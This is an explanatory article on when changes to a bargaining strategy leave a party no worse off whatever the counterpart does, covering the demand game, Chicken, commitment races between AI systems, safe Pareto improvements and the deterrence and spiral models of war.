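# Robustness of cooperative interventions under uncertainty about the other party's strategy

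## Bargaining, conflict and not knowing the other side's strategy

A cooperative intervention is a change that a party to a negotiation makes beforehand to its own strategy, preferences or commitments, to make conflict less likely or less costly. For example, a government might tell its envoy to settle for less than planned, a company might show its accounts to a union, or the developer of an AI system might train the system to ignore threats. Such a change is robust if it leaves things no worse than they would otherwise have been, whatever strategy the other party is using. Many sensible-looking changes are not robust. An envoy told to settle for less will avoid a ruinous quarrel with a stubborn counterpart, but a counterpart who hears of the orders can ask for more.

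The subject belongs to game theory and bargaining theory. Much of the recent writing concerns AI systems, which may become able to bind themselves to promises and threats in ways that people cannot. This literature uses "bargaining" broadly. Anthony DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) follows the economist Thomas Schelling in applying the word to any attempt to resolve a dispute over resources, including lawsuits and diplomacy. DiGiovanni works at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with catastrophic conflict between AI systems.

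### The demand game

Game theory describes an interaction by its players, the actions each can take, and payoffs, which are numbers that measure how much each player wants each outcome. A strategy is a player's full plan, including how it will respond to whatever it learns about the others.

Suppose two parties have 100 to divide. Each demands a share without seeing the other's demand. If the demands sum to 100 or less, each party gets what it demanded. If they sum to more, the result is conflict, and each party gets minus 40. This is a variant of a game that the mathematician John Nash devised in the 1950s. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tests language models on Nash's version. Two players claim shares of 100 tokens, and both get zero if their claims total more than 100. A payoff of minus 40 better fits wars and long lawsuits,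 which can leave both sides worse off than if they had walked away with nothing.

The standard prediction for rational players is a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player could do better by changing only its own. If A demands 70, B does best to demand 30, because asking for 29 would get it 1 less and asking for 31 would bring conflict. Likewise, if B demands 30, A does best to demand 70. So 70–30 is an equilibrium, but so are 50–50 and 10–90. In general, if A demands *x*, B's best reply is 100 − *x*, which is never below zero and so always beats the minus 40 from conflict. Even 100–0 is an equilibrium, because B would get minus 40 instead of zero if it demanded more. With whole-number demands, there are 101 equilibria in which the demands sum to exactly 100. No other pair of fixed demands is an equilibrium, because if the sum is below 100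 either party could gain by asking for more, and if it is above 100 either could gain by cutting its demand to what the other leaves.

Equilibrium reasoning thus identifies the exact splits but gives no way to choose among them, a problem economists call equilibrium selection. If both parties demand 60, one is playing its part in the 60–40 split and the other is playing its part in the 40–60 split. Each demand would make sense against an opponent who demanded 40, but when both parties demand 60, each loses 40.

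Both parties want to avoid conflict, but that doesn't help them agree on a split. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. Every exact split, whether 50–50 or 99–1, is a Pareto improvement on conflict, but no exact split is a Pareto improvement on another, because whatever one party gains the other loses.

Negotiations over several things at once have even more equilibria. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) includes a game in which two players each assign every disk on a board to one player or the other, and both are penalized for each disk they assign differently. Any division that both players choose is an equilibrium, so a board with ten disks has 1,024 equilibria.

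### Chicken

In Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and each must either dare (keep going) or swerve. The payoffs below come from Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*. Each pair lists driver A's payoff first.

| | B dares | B swerves |
|---|---|---|
| A dares | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| A swerves | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

Each driver can dare or swerve, and does best to choose the opposite of what they expect the other to do. The game therefore has two equilibria in fixed actions, in which one driver dares and the other swerves. In a third equilibrium, both drivers choose at random, each daring with probability 1/6.

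The demand game contains a game of Chicken. Suppose each party can demand either 40 or 60, and let *p* be the probability that the counterpart demands 60. Demanding 40 yields 40 for certain. Demanding 60 yields 60 with probability 1 − *p* and minus 40 with probability *p*, which averages 60 − 100*p*, so it is better on average whenever *p* is below 20%. If each party puts the chance at 10%, each expects an average of 50 from demanding 60. Both then demand 60 and end up with minus 40, although neither has miscalculated. DiGiovanni's *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) argues that conflict is always wasteful in hindsight, but the risk of it can be worth taking for a party that has to choose its demand before it knows the other's.

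The same essay distinguishes bargaining problems from the better-known Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the players agree on the outcome they want, and a promise to cooperate if and only if the other does can get them there. In Chicken and the demand game, they want different outcomes, so such a promise doesn't settle which outcome to aim for.

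### Why the counterpart's strategy stays unknown

Even if the drivers can talk beforehand, they may fail to agree, for reasons that Sauerberg and Oesterheld explain. The drivers could, for instance, toss a coin over who swerves, which in the table above is worth 3 to each on average. Whether this is an improvement depends on what would have happened without it (the baseline), which can be quite unclear when there are several equilibria. The drivers may also hold different beliefs about the baseline. If each expects to dare while the other swerves, each expects 5, and neither will accept a coin toss worth 3. They cannot resolve this by comparing expectations honestly, because each has reason to say that it expects to win, whatever it really thinks.

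Private information makes matters worse. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes the trade-off a bargainer faces when it does not know how much the other party values a deal or what that party would do without one. A bigger demand brings more if the other party accepts it, but is more likely to be refused. If the counterpart would lose only 5 from conflict rather than 40, it should demand 60 instead of 40 as long as it puts the chance of conflict below about 31%. If it would lose 40, that threshold would be 20%. The counterpart can't prove that it would lose only 5 just by saying so, since a party that would lose 40 would gain by making the same claim. Hammond and colleagues add that such failures come from the parties' incentives rather than from lack of ability, so more capable AI systems will not necessarily avoid them.

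In *Taboo “equilibrium”*, DiGiovanni doubts that intelligent parties can reliably reach an equilibrium by studying each other's past conduct or by asking what they would do in the other's place. There are formal results in which players who learn from past conduct come to play an equilibrium. But a counterpart's record mostly comes from smaller disputes under different rules, and the counterpart has been revising its own beliefs throughout, so it is unclear how to extrapolate from that record to a single momentous negotiation. Introspection works between parties that reason alike in detail, but rational parties may fall into several clusters that reason differently from one another.

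The experiments so far fit this picture, though they are far from high-stakes bargaining. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared 216 people, several language models and purpose-built statistical agents in the same bargaining games. The statistical agents made aggressive offers, which the others often rejected, but still made the largest gains. People and language models used different strategies but gained about the same amount. In *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026), language-model agents bargained over the use of the road and reached agreement in 750 of 1,080 trials. Pairs with fairness-minded objectives generally agreed more often than aggressive pairs. Those objectives were assigned, so the failure rate doesn't predict how often bargaining would fail in real traffic, but the results do show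 how much the outcome depends on the counterpart's objectives, which a party might not be able to see.

### Commitments and the 60% lock-in

A party can try to avoid having to guess the other side's strategy by committing first. Hammond and colleagues define a commitment as binding oneself to a course of action, so that backing out is impossible or carries a penalty, and call it credible when others believe the party will follow through. The classic example, which the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* also uses, is the driver in Chicken who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window. The other driver must then swerve or crash. In the demand game, if one party visibly commits to demanding 60, the other can only choose between a payoff of 40 and a payoff of minus 40.

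Commitments can support cooperation, as when a party binds itself to keep its side of a treaty, but they can also support threats, which are commitments to do harm unless the counterpart gives way. Hammond and colleagues give the example of ransomware, which works better when the hacker can credibly promise to restore the victim's files on payment. Whoever commits first gains the advantage, so every party has reason to hurry. Kokotajlo (2019) warned in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that parties who choose purely by expected consequences will want to commit as early as possible, sometimes with disastrous results.

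DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) gives an example in which two AI systems can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource. Each system can verify the other's commitment only some time after it is made, so both may lock in 60% before learning what the other has done, and neither can then retreat. In the demand game, each would receive minus 40, although either commitment would have succeeded alone.

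The obvious fix is to add an escape clause to the commitment, so that a party demands 60 but drops to 40 if its counterpart turns out to have locked in an incompatible demand. Against a counterpart that has already locked in 60, the clause raises the party's payoff by 80, from minus 40 to 40. But a counterpart that has not yet committed and can read the clause knows that it can get 60 without conflict. If the clause instead commits the party to accepting whatever is left over, the counterpart can demand 95. DiGiovanni argues that each party, foreseeing this, may prefer to leave the clause out.

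If both parties include the drop to 40, each gets 40. If only one does, it gets 40 and the other gets 60. If neither does, each gets minus 40. These are the same payoffs as in the choice between demanding 40 and demanding 60, so the parties are playing Chicken again, this time over who includes the clause.

Looking before committing has a similar problem. Suppose a trusted server records each party's commitments, and a party may consult it before making its own. A party that looks can avoid conflict by demanding only what the other party's commitment leaves. But the counterpart can anticipate this and, as DiGiovanni points out, write its commitment to demand more from anyone who has looked. A party that looks is therefore safe from conflict but may get only 10, while one that commits without looking may get 60 or minus 40. A party with enough appetite for risk will choose not to look, so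 some uncertainty about strategies remains.

DiGiovanni argues that even parties with excellent powers of commitment have no guarantee that their demands will be compatible. This does not make conflict inevitable, and DiGiovanni does not claim that it does. The 2023 essay predicts that capable AI systems will, on the whole, avoid catastrophic conflict, partly because a wider range of counterparts will accept a fair demand than a hawkish one.

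### Changes meant to reduce conflict

An intervention has to come before the interaction, and it has to be deliberate. A party that lowers its demand halfway through the haggling, because it has learned something, is carrying out the strategy it already had. A party that rewrites that strategy beforehand, or retrains the agent that will negotiate for it, is intervening. The main kinds are these:

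- Softening. The party asks for less or concedes more readily, say by moving its demand from 60 to 45.
- Firmness. The party binds itself to refuse threats, or to refuse any share below one it considers fair, in the hope that counterparts will stop trying.
- Transparency. The party lets its counterpart inspect its private information or its strategy. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022), in *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure*, study a guarded form, in which a party reveals what it knows only under certain conditions.
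- Cheaper conflict. The party reduces what a failed negotiation costs, from minus 40 to minus 10 for example. Two AI systems might agree to abide by the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one.
- Conditional promises. The party commits to cooperate if and only if its counterpart has made the same commitment.

Economists and political scientists have long studied the human versions of these problems. James Fearon's 1995 article on rationalist explanations for war, which asks why states fight when both would gain from a settlement, is still a common starting point. Work on AI systems comes from computer scientists such as Caspar Oesterheld at Carnegie Mellon University, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, and from the Cooperative AI Foundation, which published the report by Hammond and colleagues. Hammond and colleagues caution that an intervention is unlikely to help self-interested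 developers who build their agents independently if it requires every agent to use the same learning algorithm or someone to modify all the agents' objectives. Such a developer can change only its own agent.

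## What it means for an intervention to be robust

Suppose that party A would by default demand 60 in the demand game, and that it can still change its strategy before play begins. Let *s* be A's original strategy, *t* the counterpart's strategy, and *u*(*s*, *t*) a score for the outcome when the two meet, with higher scores better. An intervention is a map *f* that turns *s* into a new strategy *f*(*s*). It is robust over a set *T* of counterpart strategies if

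*u*(*f*(*s*), *t*) ≥ *u*(*s*, *t*) for every *t* in *T*.

Doing nothing satisfies this condition, so an intervention worth making must also score strictly higher against at least one *t*. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) applies a condition of the same form to both parties at once. Safe Pareto improvements are the strictest case, in which neither party may end up worse off, whatever pair of strategies they started with.

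The table gives A's payoff for the baseline and for four changes to it. The "reader" in the last column is a counterpart that inspects A's strategy first. It demands 60 if A would settle for 40 or less, and otherwise demands 40.

| A's strategy | B demands 40 | B demands 50 | B demands 60 | B is a reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand 60 (baseline) | 60 | −40 | −40 | 60 |
| Demand 45 | 45 | 45 | −40 | 45 |
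| Demand 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Demand 60, but drop to 40 if B has locked in an incompatible demand | 60 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Demand 60, with conflict costing 10 instead of 40 | 60 | −10 | −10 | 60 |

Demanding 45 fails in the first column, where A gets 15 less than it would have. The escape clause does at least as well as the baseline in the first three columns but fails in the fourth, because the reader takes 60 from anyone with such a clause. Making conflict less damaging is the only change here that passes in all four columns, and even it would fail against a counterpart that demanded more on learning of the change.

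### Choices hidden in the definition

The escape clause is robust if *T* contains only fixed demands, but not if *T* includes the reader. DiGiovanni and colleagues give a similar case, in which each party lists the outcomes it would accept if the main negotiation failed. Adding a modest outcome to the list can rescue a deal with a stubborn counterpart, but with a more generous counterpart it can displace an outcome the party would have preferred.

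Xandri also had to choose a set of beliefs in *Credible Reforms* (2016), where a government's policy must win citizens' trust whichever belief in the set they hold. The result is more robust if the set is larger, and trivial if it is small. Xandri allows any belief consistent with everyone being rational, knowing that everyone else is rational, and so on.

The baseline matters just as much, because a demand of 50 is a concession for a party that would have demanded 60 and an escalation for one that would have demanded 40. A party may not know its own baseline. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, consider parties who have representatives negotiate for them because they trust the representatives' judgment more than their own, and who therefore can't predict what the representatives will do. The condition then has to hold for every *s* the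 representatives might choose, as well as for every *t*. When every *t* is a fixed demand, an instruction to demand 50 can't meet this condition, but an instruction to make whatever demand seems best, with less damaging conflict, can.

Whether an intervention is robust also depends on the measure, *u*. If *u* is the chance of avoiding conflict, cutting the demand from 60 to 45 is robust over fixed demands, because any demand compatible with 60 is also compatible with 45. Conceding everything does better still, because no demand from 0 to 100 conflicts with a demand of 0, even if the counterpart reads A's strategy. But if *u* is A's own payoff, conceding everything is not robust, because A loses 60 against a counterpart that would have demanded 40. It also isn't robust if the measure requires both parties to do at least as well as before. With demands fixed, making conflict less harmful doesn't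 change the chance that it happens.

In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) found this conflict between measures in experiments with learning agents. In one of their games, two players repeatedly choose between two options. If both choose the first, they get 4 and 1. If both choose the second, they get 2 each, and if their choices differ, they get nothing. Agents that could switch between standards of fairness agreed more often than agents with a single standard. But a flexible agent ends up following the standard of any counterpart that refuses to switch. A player who could have got 4 by refusing to switch against a flexible counterpart may get only 2 by being flexible too. Stastny and colleagues call this a tradeoff between robustness and exploitability. By "robustness" they mean that cooperation survives with many different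 counterparts, which is closer to the chance of avoiding conflict than to the player's own payoff.

The measure could also belong to an outsider. In *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) consider someone who picks the game that two other people will play, and allow any ranking of outcomes, including one that favours a single player or the chooser.

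The definition holds *t* fixed, so only A's strategy changes. If the counterpart's strategy also changes, from *t* to *g*(*t*), the condition becomes *u*(*f*(*s*), *g*(*t*)) ≥ *u*(*s*, *t*). Some changes help only if both sides make them. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's 2021 example, two countries claim the same desert. Each gets 1 if both press their claims without armies, and minus 3 if they go to war. But a country that disarms alone gets minus 5 while its armed neighbour gets 5, so each must make its own disarmament conditional on the other's.

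### How robustness differs from similar ideas

A change can raise a party's expected payoff without being robust. Suppose A thinks there is a 70% chance that the counterpart will demand 40 and a 30% chance that it will demand 50. Demanding 60 then brings A 30 on average, while demanding 50 brings 50 for certain. Cutting the demand from 60 to 50 raises A's expected payoff, but A gets 10 less if the counterpart demands 40. The cut also raises the expected payoff only under some priors (the probabilities a party starts from). If A puts the chance of a 50 demand at 5%, demanding 60 brings 55 on average, so the cut lowers A's expected payoff. A robust change does at least as well as the baseline under every prior over *T*, because it does at least as well against each strategy in *T*.

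The concept closest to robustness is dominance. One strategy dominates another if it does at least as well against everything the counterpart might do, and better against something. When A acts alone and the intervention is judged by A's own payoff, a worthwhile robust intervention is one whose new strategy dominates the old one over *T*. But no fixed demand from 0 to 100 dominates any other. If *y* is a higher demand than *x*, then *y* earns more against a counterpart that demands 100 − *y*, but against one that demands 100 − *x*, *y* leads to conflict while *x* earns *x*. So no change from one fixed demand to another is robust for A's own payoff over all fixed demands. A robust intervention has to alter something else, such as when A gives way or how harmful conflict is.

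A cautious party might instead use maximin, which selects the strategy with the best worst case. In the demand game that strategy is to demand 0, because any positive demand could meet a demand of 100 and yield a payoff of minus 40. Demanding 0 is total surrender, which is not robust for A's own payoff. Maximin also assigns no value to the escape clause, even though the clause is robust over fixed demands. A counterpart that locks in 95 still conflicts with a demand of 40, so the worst case remains minus 40.

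Maximin guarantees more when *T* contains only rational counterparts. *Reputational Bargaining with Minimal Knowledge of Rationality* (Wolitzky, 2012) studies a bargainer who announces a demand and then, with probability ε, becomes bound to it. She knows only that her counterpart is rational and believes she will be bound with probability at least ε. She can guarantee herself a share of 1/(1 − ln ε), which is about 30% if ε is 1 in 10 and 13% if it is 1 in 1,000, by demanding exactly that share plus compensation for any delay. Without the restriction to rational counterparts, she could not guarantee herself anything, because a counterpart might demand everything and refuse all offers forever.

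Another cautious rule is to minimize the greatest possible regret, where regret is the gap between what a player got and what the best reply would have brought. Hyafil and Boutilier propose it in *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty* (2012) for players who have no probabilities for what kind of opponent they face. Halpern and Pass, in *Iterated Regret Minimization* (2008), apply it to the version of the demand game in which conflict pays zero. A player who demands *x* has a regret of 100 − *x* if the other demands nothing, and of *x* − 1 if the other demands one too many. The larger of these two regrets is smallest at 50 and 51, and applying the rule again to those two demands leaves 50. If conflict pays minus 40, the same steps lead to a demand of 31, so two parties who follow the rule leave 38 of the 100 unclaimed. Robustness rules out only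 the regret of having left the baseline.

Being part of an equilibrium offers less protection than any of these, because the counterpart may be playing a different equilibrium. If A raises its demand from 50 to 60 because 60–40 is an equilibrium, but the counterpart demands 50, A gets minus 40 instead of 50.

Game theorists also use the word "robust" for certain equilibria. In *Robustness to strategic uncertainty in the Nash demand game*, Argenton, Andersson and Weibull give each player slight doubt about the other's demand and let the doubt shrink to zero. When both players' doubts take the same form, the only equilibrium that survives is the split Nash proposed on other grounds. *Insights on the Theory of Robust Games* (2020) uses "robust game" for a game in which the players are unsure of the payoffs and each prepares for the worst. Neither usage concerns whether a change leaves a party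 worse off.

### Counterparts that react

A change can also fail to be robust even if it is good once the counterpart has adjusted to it. If A visibly commits to 60 instead of 50, a counterpart that has yet to choose does best to demand 40, and A gains 10. But if the counterpart has already locked in 50, A loses 90.

Because *t* is a full plan, the counterpart's demand can change even when *t* is held fixed. The reader, for example, has one strategy throughout, but its demand depends on what it sees. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022) draw the same distinction for repeated games in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*. To find out how Alice would have done with another strategy, one can keep Bob's actions as they were or replay the whole game and let Bob respond as his strategy dictates, but only the replay is informative if Bob adapts.

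In Loftin and Oliehoek's example, Alice gets 2 whenever she and Bob choose matching actions. One possible Bob plays the first action until Alice plays the second, then switches permanently to a safe action that gives her 1. Another possible Bob plays the second action until Alice plays the first, then makes the same switch. Whichever action Alice tries first, she loses her chance of 2 with one of these Bobs. The highest average she can guarantee is 1.5, by picking an action at random and sticking to it. They also prove that, in some games, no learning method does as well as the best fixed action against every adaptive partner, even if early mistakes do no permanent damage.

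Matching the baseline is easier than matching the best possible reply, but an adaptive counterpart can prevent either. For example, a counterpart might demand 40 if it sees A's original strategy and 100 if it sees anything else. A then gets 60 without an intervention and at most zero with one. So if *T* includes every possible way of reacting, no visible change that A makes alone is robust for its own payoff. Any useful guarantee has to exclude some counterparts, and we then have to ask whether those counterparts are likely to exist.

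A guarantee that holds after the fact (*ex post*) may not be enough to make a party adopt the change beforehand (*ex ante*). DiGiovanni and colleagues note that a safe Pareto improvement by definition leaves everyone at least as well off ex post, but that it takes a further argument to show that each party would choose it ex ante. A party might fear that its willingness to accept the improvement would weaken its bargaining position. The guarantee implies that A's expected payoff is no lower as long as A's beliefs about the counterpart stay the same, but the payoff can be lower if adopting the change makes tougher counterparts more likely.

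A party may also have a better option than either the baseline or the robust change. If A has a 30% chance of facing a demand of 50 and a 70% chance of facing a demand of 40, making conflict less harmful raises A's average payoff from 30 to 39, but demanding 50 raises it to 50. DiGiovanni attributes the general point to Oesterheld, who calls it a gap in the justification for safe Pareto improvements, because showing that they are better than the default does not show that they are better than every alternative to it.

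### Why not use a prior?

If A could say how likely each counterpart strategy was, it could compare average outcomes and would not need a guarantee. The first argument against this approach is that nobody has a sound basis for the probabilities. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who distinguished it from risks with known odds. Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that it is often unclear which equilibrium to expect, and in their 2025 paper they call equilibrium selection an unsolved and probably unsolvable problem. In the desert dispute, one could argue that the countries are in identical positions and should therefore play the game's only symmetric equilibrium, in which each sends an army with probability 1/4 and war breaks out one time in sixteen. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that many games are not symmetric.

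Even if each party has a prior, the two may disagree about the default, like the drivers in Chicken who each expected the other to swerve. They can't resolve the disagreement by sharing their forecasts, since each has reason to misstate its own. Being able to make binding promises doesn't solve the problem either. Sauerberg and Oesterheld explain that, according to many theorems, parties with this ability can reach any outcome that gives each at least what it could secure alone, but they still have to agree on one of those outcomes. If a change improves on the default whatever the default turns out to be, the parties can accept it without agreeing on a forecast or revealing one.

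Disagreement and misstatement are obstacles to joint agreements, but they matter much less to a developer who changes only its own agent, since nobody else has to accept its probabilities. For such a developer, the argument rests almost entirely on the claim that there is no sound basis for a prior. A believer in expected utility would reject that claim and say that a party with imperfect probabilities should still use the best ones it has.

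Insisting on a guarantee can mean giving up a large average gain. Suppose A is 99% sure that the counterpart will demand 50 and thinks there is a 1% chance that it will demand 40. A's average payoff is minus 39 if it sticks with 60 and 50 if it switches to 50. The switch isn't robust, because A would lose 10 by switching if the counterpart demanded 40. A party that accepted only robust changes would therefore give up an average gain of 89 to avoid a 1% chance of losing 10. One could drop the unlikely strategy from *T*, but deciding which strategies are too unlikely to count already takes some judgment of probability.

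Bewley's *Knightian decision theory. Part I* takes one of the positions in between. A person has a set of probability distributions instead of one, and leaves the status quo only for something better under all of them. Demanding 50 beats demanding 60 whenever the chance of meeting a 50 is above 10%. If A is sure only that this chance lies between 20% and 99%, it can switch to 50. If the range is 5% to 99%, A keeps demanding 60, although most of the range favours switching. A wide enough range of priors therefore keeps a party at a bad status quo.

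Another rule for the same situation, maxmin expected utility, is to pick the option whose lowest average payoff across the priors is highest. With the range from 5% to 99%, A would switch, because demanding 60 could average as little as minus 39. This kind of doubt tends to make a party demand less in games like this one, where the best reply to a higher demand is a lower one. *The effect of ambiguity in strategic environments* (2022) reports Eichberger and Kelsey's finding that, in such games, more uncertainty about the other players' actions shifts the equilibrium in a direction better for everyone. They found the opposite in games where the best reply to a higher choice is also a higher one.

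In *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport* (2025), Lanzetti, Fricker and colleagues have each player guard against departures from a prediction of what the others will do. The larger the departures they allow for, the further the result moves from an ordinary Nash equilibrium towards maximin. In their experiments, which included congestion games and competition between firms, this caution often raised the players' equilibrium payoffs. But all the players were cautious, so a party that changes only its own strategy can't count on the same gain.

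## How changing demands can backfire

Suppose party A would by default claim 30 of the 100 in the demand game. One adviser worries about conflict and wants A to claim 25. Another thinks a claim of 30 encourages the other party to be greedy and wants A to claim 45. The table shows what A gets from each claim against four counterparts. The last counterpart sees A's claim and then claims whatever is left.

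| A's claim | B claims 50 | B claims 60 | B claims 75 | B claims whatever is left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 (baseline) | 30 | 30 | −40 | 30 |
| 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 45 | 45 | −40 | −40 | 45 |

If B claims 75, the cut to 25 works as the first adviser hoped, because the two claims no longer exceed the 100 available and A gets 25 instead of minus 40. If B claims 50, A loses 5, which goes unclaimed. If B takes whatever is left, the 5 goes to B, who now gets 75 instead of 70. A has become exploitable, because its restraint lets B gain by demanding more.

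Raising A's claim from 30 to 45 gains A 15 if B claims 50 or takes whatever is left. But if B claims 60, the claims add up to 105. A then drops from 30 to minus 40 and B from 60 to minus 40, a combined loss of 170.

DiGiovanni names two ways an attempt to reduce conflict can backfire. It can lead a party to raise its demands, which may then clash with the other party's, or to lower them, which can make it exploitable. Advice to be firm often means demanding more, since a party that vows to refuse any share below 45 has raised its demand to 45.

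A loses less by claiming too little than by claiming too much. Cutting the claim from 30 to 25 leaves A 5 worse off if B claims 70 or less and 65 better off if B claims between 71 and 75. The cut therefore helps on average if B is more than one-thirteenth as likely to claim in the higher range as to claim 70 or less. Raising the claim to 45 leaves A 15 better off if B claims 55 or less and 70 worse off if B claims between 56 and 70, so it helps on average only if the lower claims are almost five times as likely. These figures favour a lower claim, but only if B's claim doesn't depend on A's. If B discovers that pressing A yields 5, B can press again, and six such cuts would reduce A's claim from 30 to zero.

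### Why every unconditional change has a victim

Every change from one fixed claim to another hurts A against at least one possible strategy of the other party, because no fixed claim dominates another. This result does not depend on the numbers 25, 30 and 45.

Choosing the claim at random doesn't help. To see why, imagine a counterpart that also picks its claim at random, in such a way that a claim of *x* by A avoids conflict with probability 40/(40 + *x*). A claim of 60, for example, avoids conflict 40% of the time. A's average payoff is then

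*x* · 40/(40 + *x*) − 40 · *x*/(40 + *x*) = 0,

whatever *x* is. Every fixed claim averages exactly zero against this counterpart, and so does every lottery over claims. The counterpart's own lottery gives some chance to each whole number from 0 to 100. If a change in A's behaviour helped against one of those numbers and hurt against none, A's average would rise above zero, which cannot happen. So any unconditional change that helps A against one fixed claim hurts it against another. The same proof works for any other cost of conflict, put in place of the 40.

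The proof assumes that A's claim doesn't depend on what B does and that conflict stays as harmful as before. A design that is robust for A's own payoff must therefore either make A's claim depend on the counterpart or leave the claim unchanged and make conflict less harmful. DiGiovanni calls a change demand-preserving if each party still makes the demands of its original strategy. Both options are risky because a counterpart can exploit a condition it has read, and parties who expect conflict to do little harm may demand more in the first place.

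The proof's conclusion would also not apply if A knew enough about B's strategy. If A could be sure that B would never claim between 56 and 70, A could safely raise its own claim from 30 to 45. A long-running dispute in international relations depends on whether governments can know this sort of thing about each other.

### Deterrence and the spiral model

The political scientist Robert Jervis set out the dispute in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* (2017), a handout for an MIT course on American foreign policy, summarizes it as two accounts of how wars begin. Both start with a government misjudging how its rival will react.

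In the deterrence model, a state makes concessions in the hope that its rival will behave better. The rival concludes that its threats produced the concessions, so it makes more threats and demands. When the state finally decides to stand firm, the rival doesn't believe its warnings, goes too far and sets off a war, so standing firm from the start would have been safer.

In the spiral model, a state threatens or punishes its rival in the hope of better behaviour. The rival becomes frightened or offended, and more willing to use force. The first state concludes that its punishment was too mild and increases it. Two states with only minor disagreements can reach the brink of war this way, when conciliation would have been safer.

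Each model fits some rivals. According to the handout, concessions are most dangerous when a rival knows its aims are larger than it admits, because it will then take any concession as weakness. They are also riskier if the rival is strong, its claims are illegitimate, or its gains will help it take more later. But some aggressors sincerely believe they are the injured party, and the handout suggests, with reference to Wilhelmine Germany, that appeasing them may be safer than threatening them. A government may therefore identify an aggressor correctly and still choose the wrong policy.

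A government may also fail to notice the mistake. Governments tend to believe that circumstances forced them to take harsh measures, and to assume that their rival knows this. They then see the rival's angry response as unprovoked malice, which seems to call for more firmness.

The demand game represents the opportunist of the deterrence model fairly well, as the counterpart that takes whatever is left, but it represents the frightened state badly. If A raises its claim to 45, the counterpart in the demand game does best to lower its own claim, whereas a frightened state responds to toughness by being tough itself. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023), in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, use a game that captures this response. Each of two players chooses to be dovish or hawkish. Normal players get 1 each if both are dovish and 0 each if both are hawkish. If only one is hawkish, the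 hawk gets *g*, which is less than 1, and the dove gets −*l*. A normal player therefore wants to match the other player's choice. Bad players are always hawkish, and each player assigns probability μ to the other being bad.

Let *g* be 0.5 and *l* be 1. Even if all normal players are dovish, being dovish gives an average of (1 − μ) − μ, while being hawkish gives 0.5(1 − μ). The dovish choice is better only if μ is below one third. In general, the threshold is (1 − *g*)/(1 − *g* + *l*), so it falls as a dove's potential loss, *l*, rises. Above the threshold, two normal players are both hawkish even though both would prefer peace, and each gets 0 instead of 1.

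Now suppose one side can visibly commit to a policy before the other chooses. Committing to be dovish yields a payoff of 1 against a normal counterpart and −1 against a bad one. Committing to be hawkish yields 0 against both, since a normal counterpart will then be hawkish too. So here too neither fixed policy is safe, because the wrong one for the counterpart yields 1 less than the other would.

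Andrew Kydd, who gave the spiral model its standard mathematical form, concluded from a one-shot version that wars between states that only want security should make up a small share of all conflicts, especially as information improves. Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that this need not hold if the game is repeated and players sometimes misread each other's actions. A player that doesn't know its dovish move looked hawkish will mistake the other side's response for aggression. In their model, such conflicts can remain quite likely even as the chance of any one misreading shrinks towards zero.

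### Evidence from real crises

Historical studies support both models to some extent. Paul Huth's *Extended Deterrence and the Outbreak of War* (1988) examined 58 cases in which a state tried to deter an attack on a country it was protecting. Deterrence was more likely to fail if the defender had either backed down under pressure or refused to compromise in earlier confrontations with the same opponent. Defenders did better if they answered the attacker's diplomatic and military moves in kind, or if they could prevent a quick victory.

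Danilovic and Clare (2021), in *Flexibility and Firmness in Crisis Bargaining*, studied how the main parties bargained in international crises from 1918 to 2015. Crises tended to end peacefully, and without one-sided concessions, when both parties combined firmness with flexibility. Pure firmness seldom made an opponent yield, and war was most likely when both sides chose it. But leaders choose their approach with a particular opponent in mind, so some pairs that stood firm may already have been closer to war.

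American troops abroad can reassure an ally and alarm its neighbour at the same time. At RAND, a research organization that does much of its work for the US military, Angela O'Mahony and colleagues (2017) found that where US troops were nearby, wars between states were less likely on average, but shows of force and threats were more likely. A later RAND study, *Understanding the Deterrent Impact of U.S. Overseas Forces* (Frederick, Watts and colleagues, 2020), separated the troops by type. Heavy ground forces stationed near the country under threat, though not necessarily inside it, were associated with less conflict. Light ground forces inside its borders were associated with more disputes but not more wars, though this finding depends heavily on one host country, Japan. One possible explanation is that light forces are mobile enough to look threatening but too weak to deter.

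Frederick and colleagues also looked at about two dozen crises in which the United States quickly sent forces. Just over a quarter of these escalated to major clashes or war, compared with about two thirds of all crises. None escalated after the United States sent ground forces. Yet the countries it supported were no more likely to achieve their aims than countries without such help. In terms of the demand game, the deployments seem to have made conflict less likely without winning the protected side a larger share. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were so few cases and the United States chose where to intervene.

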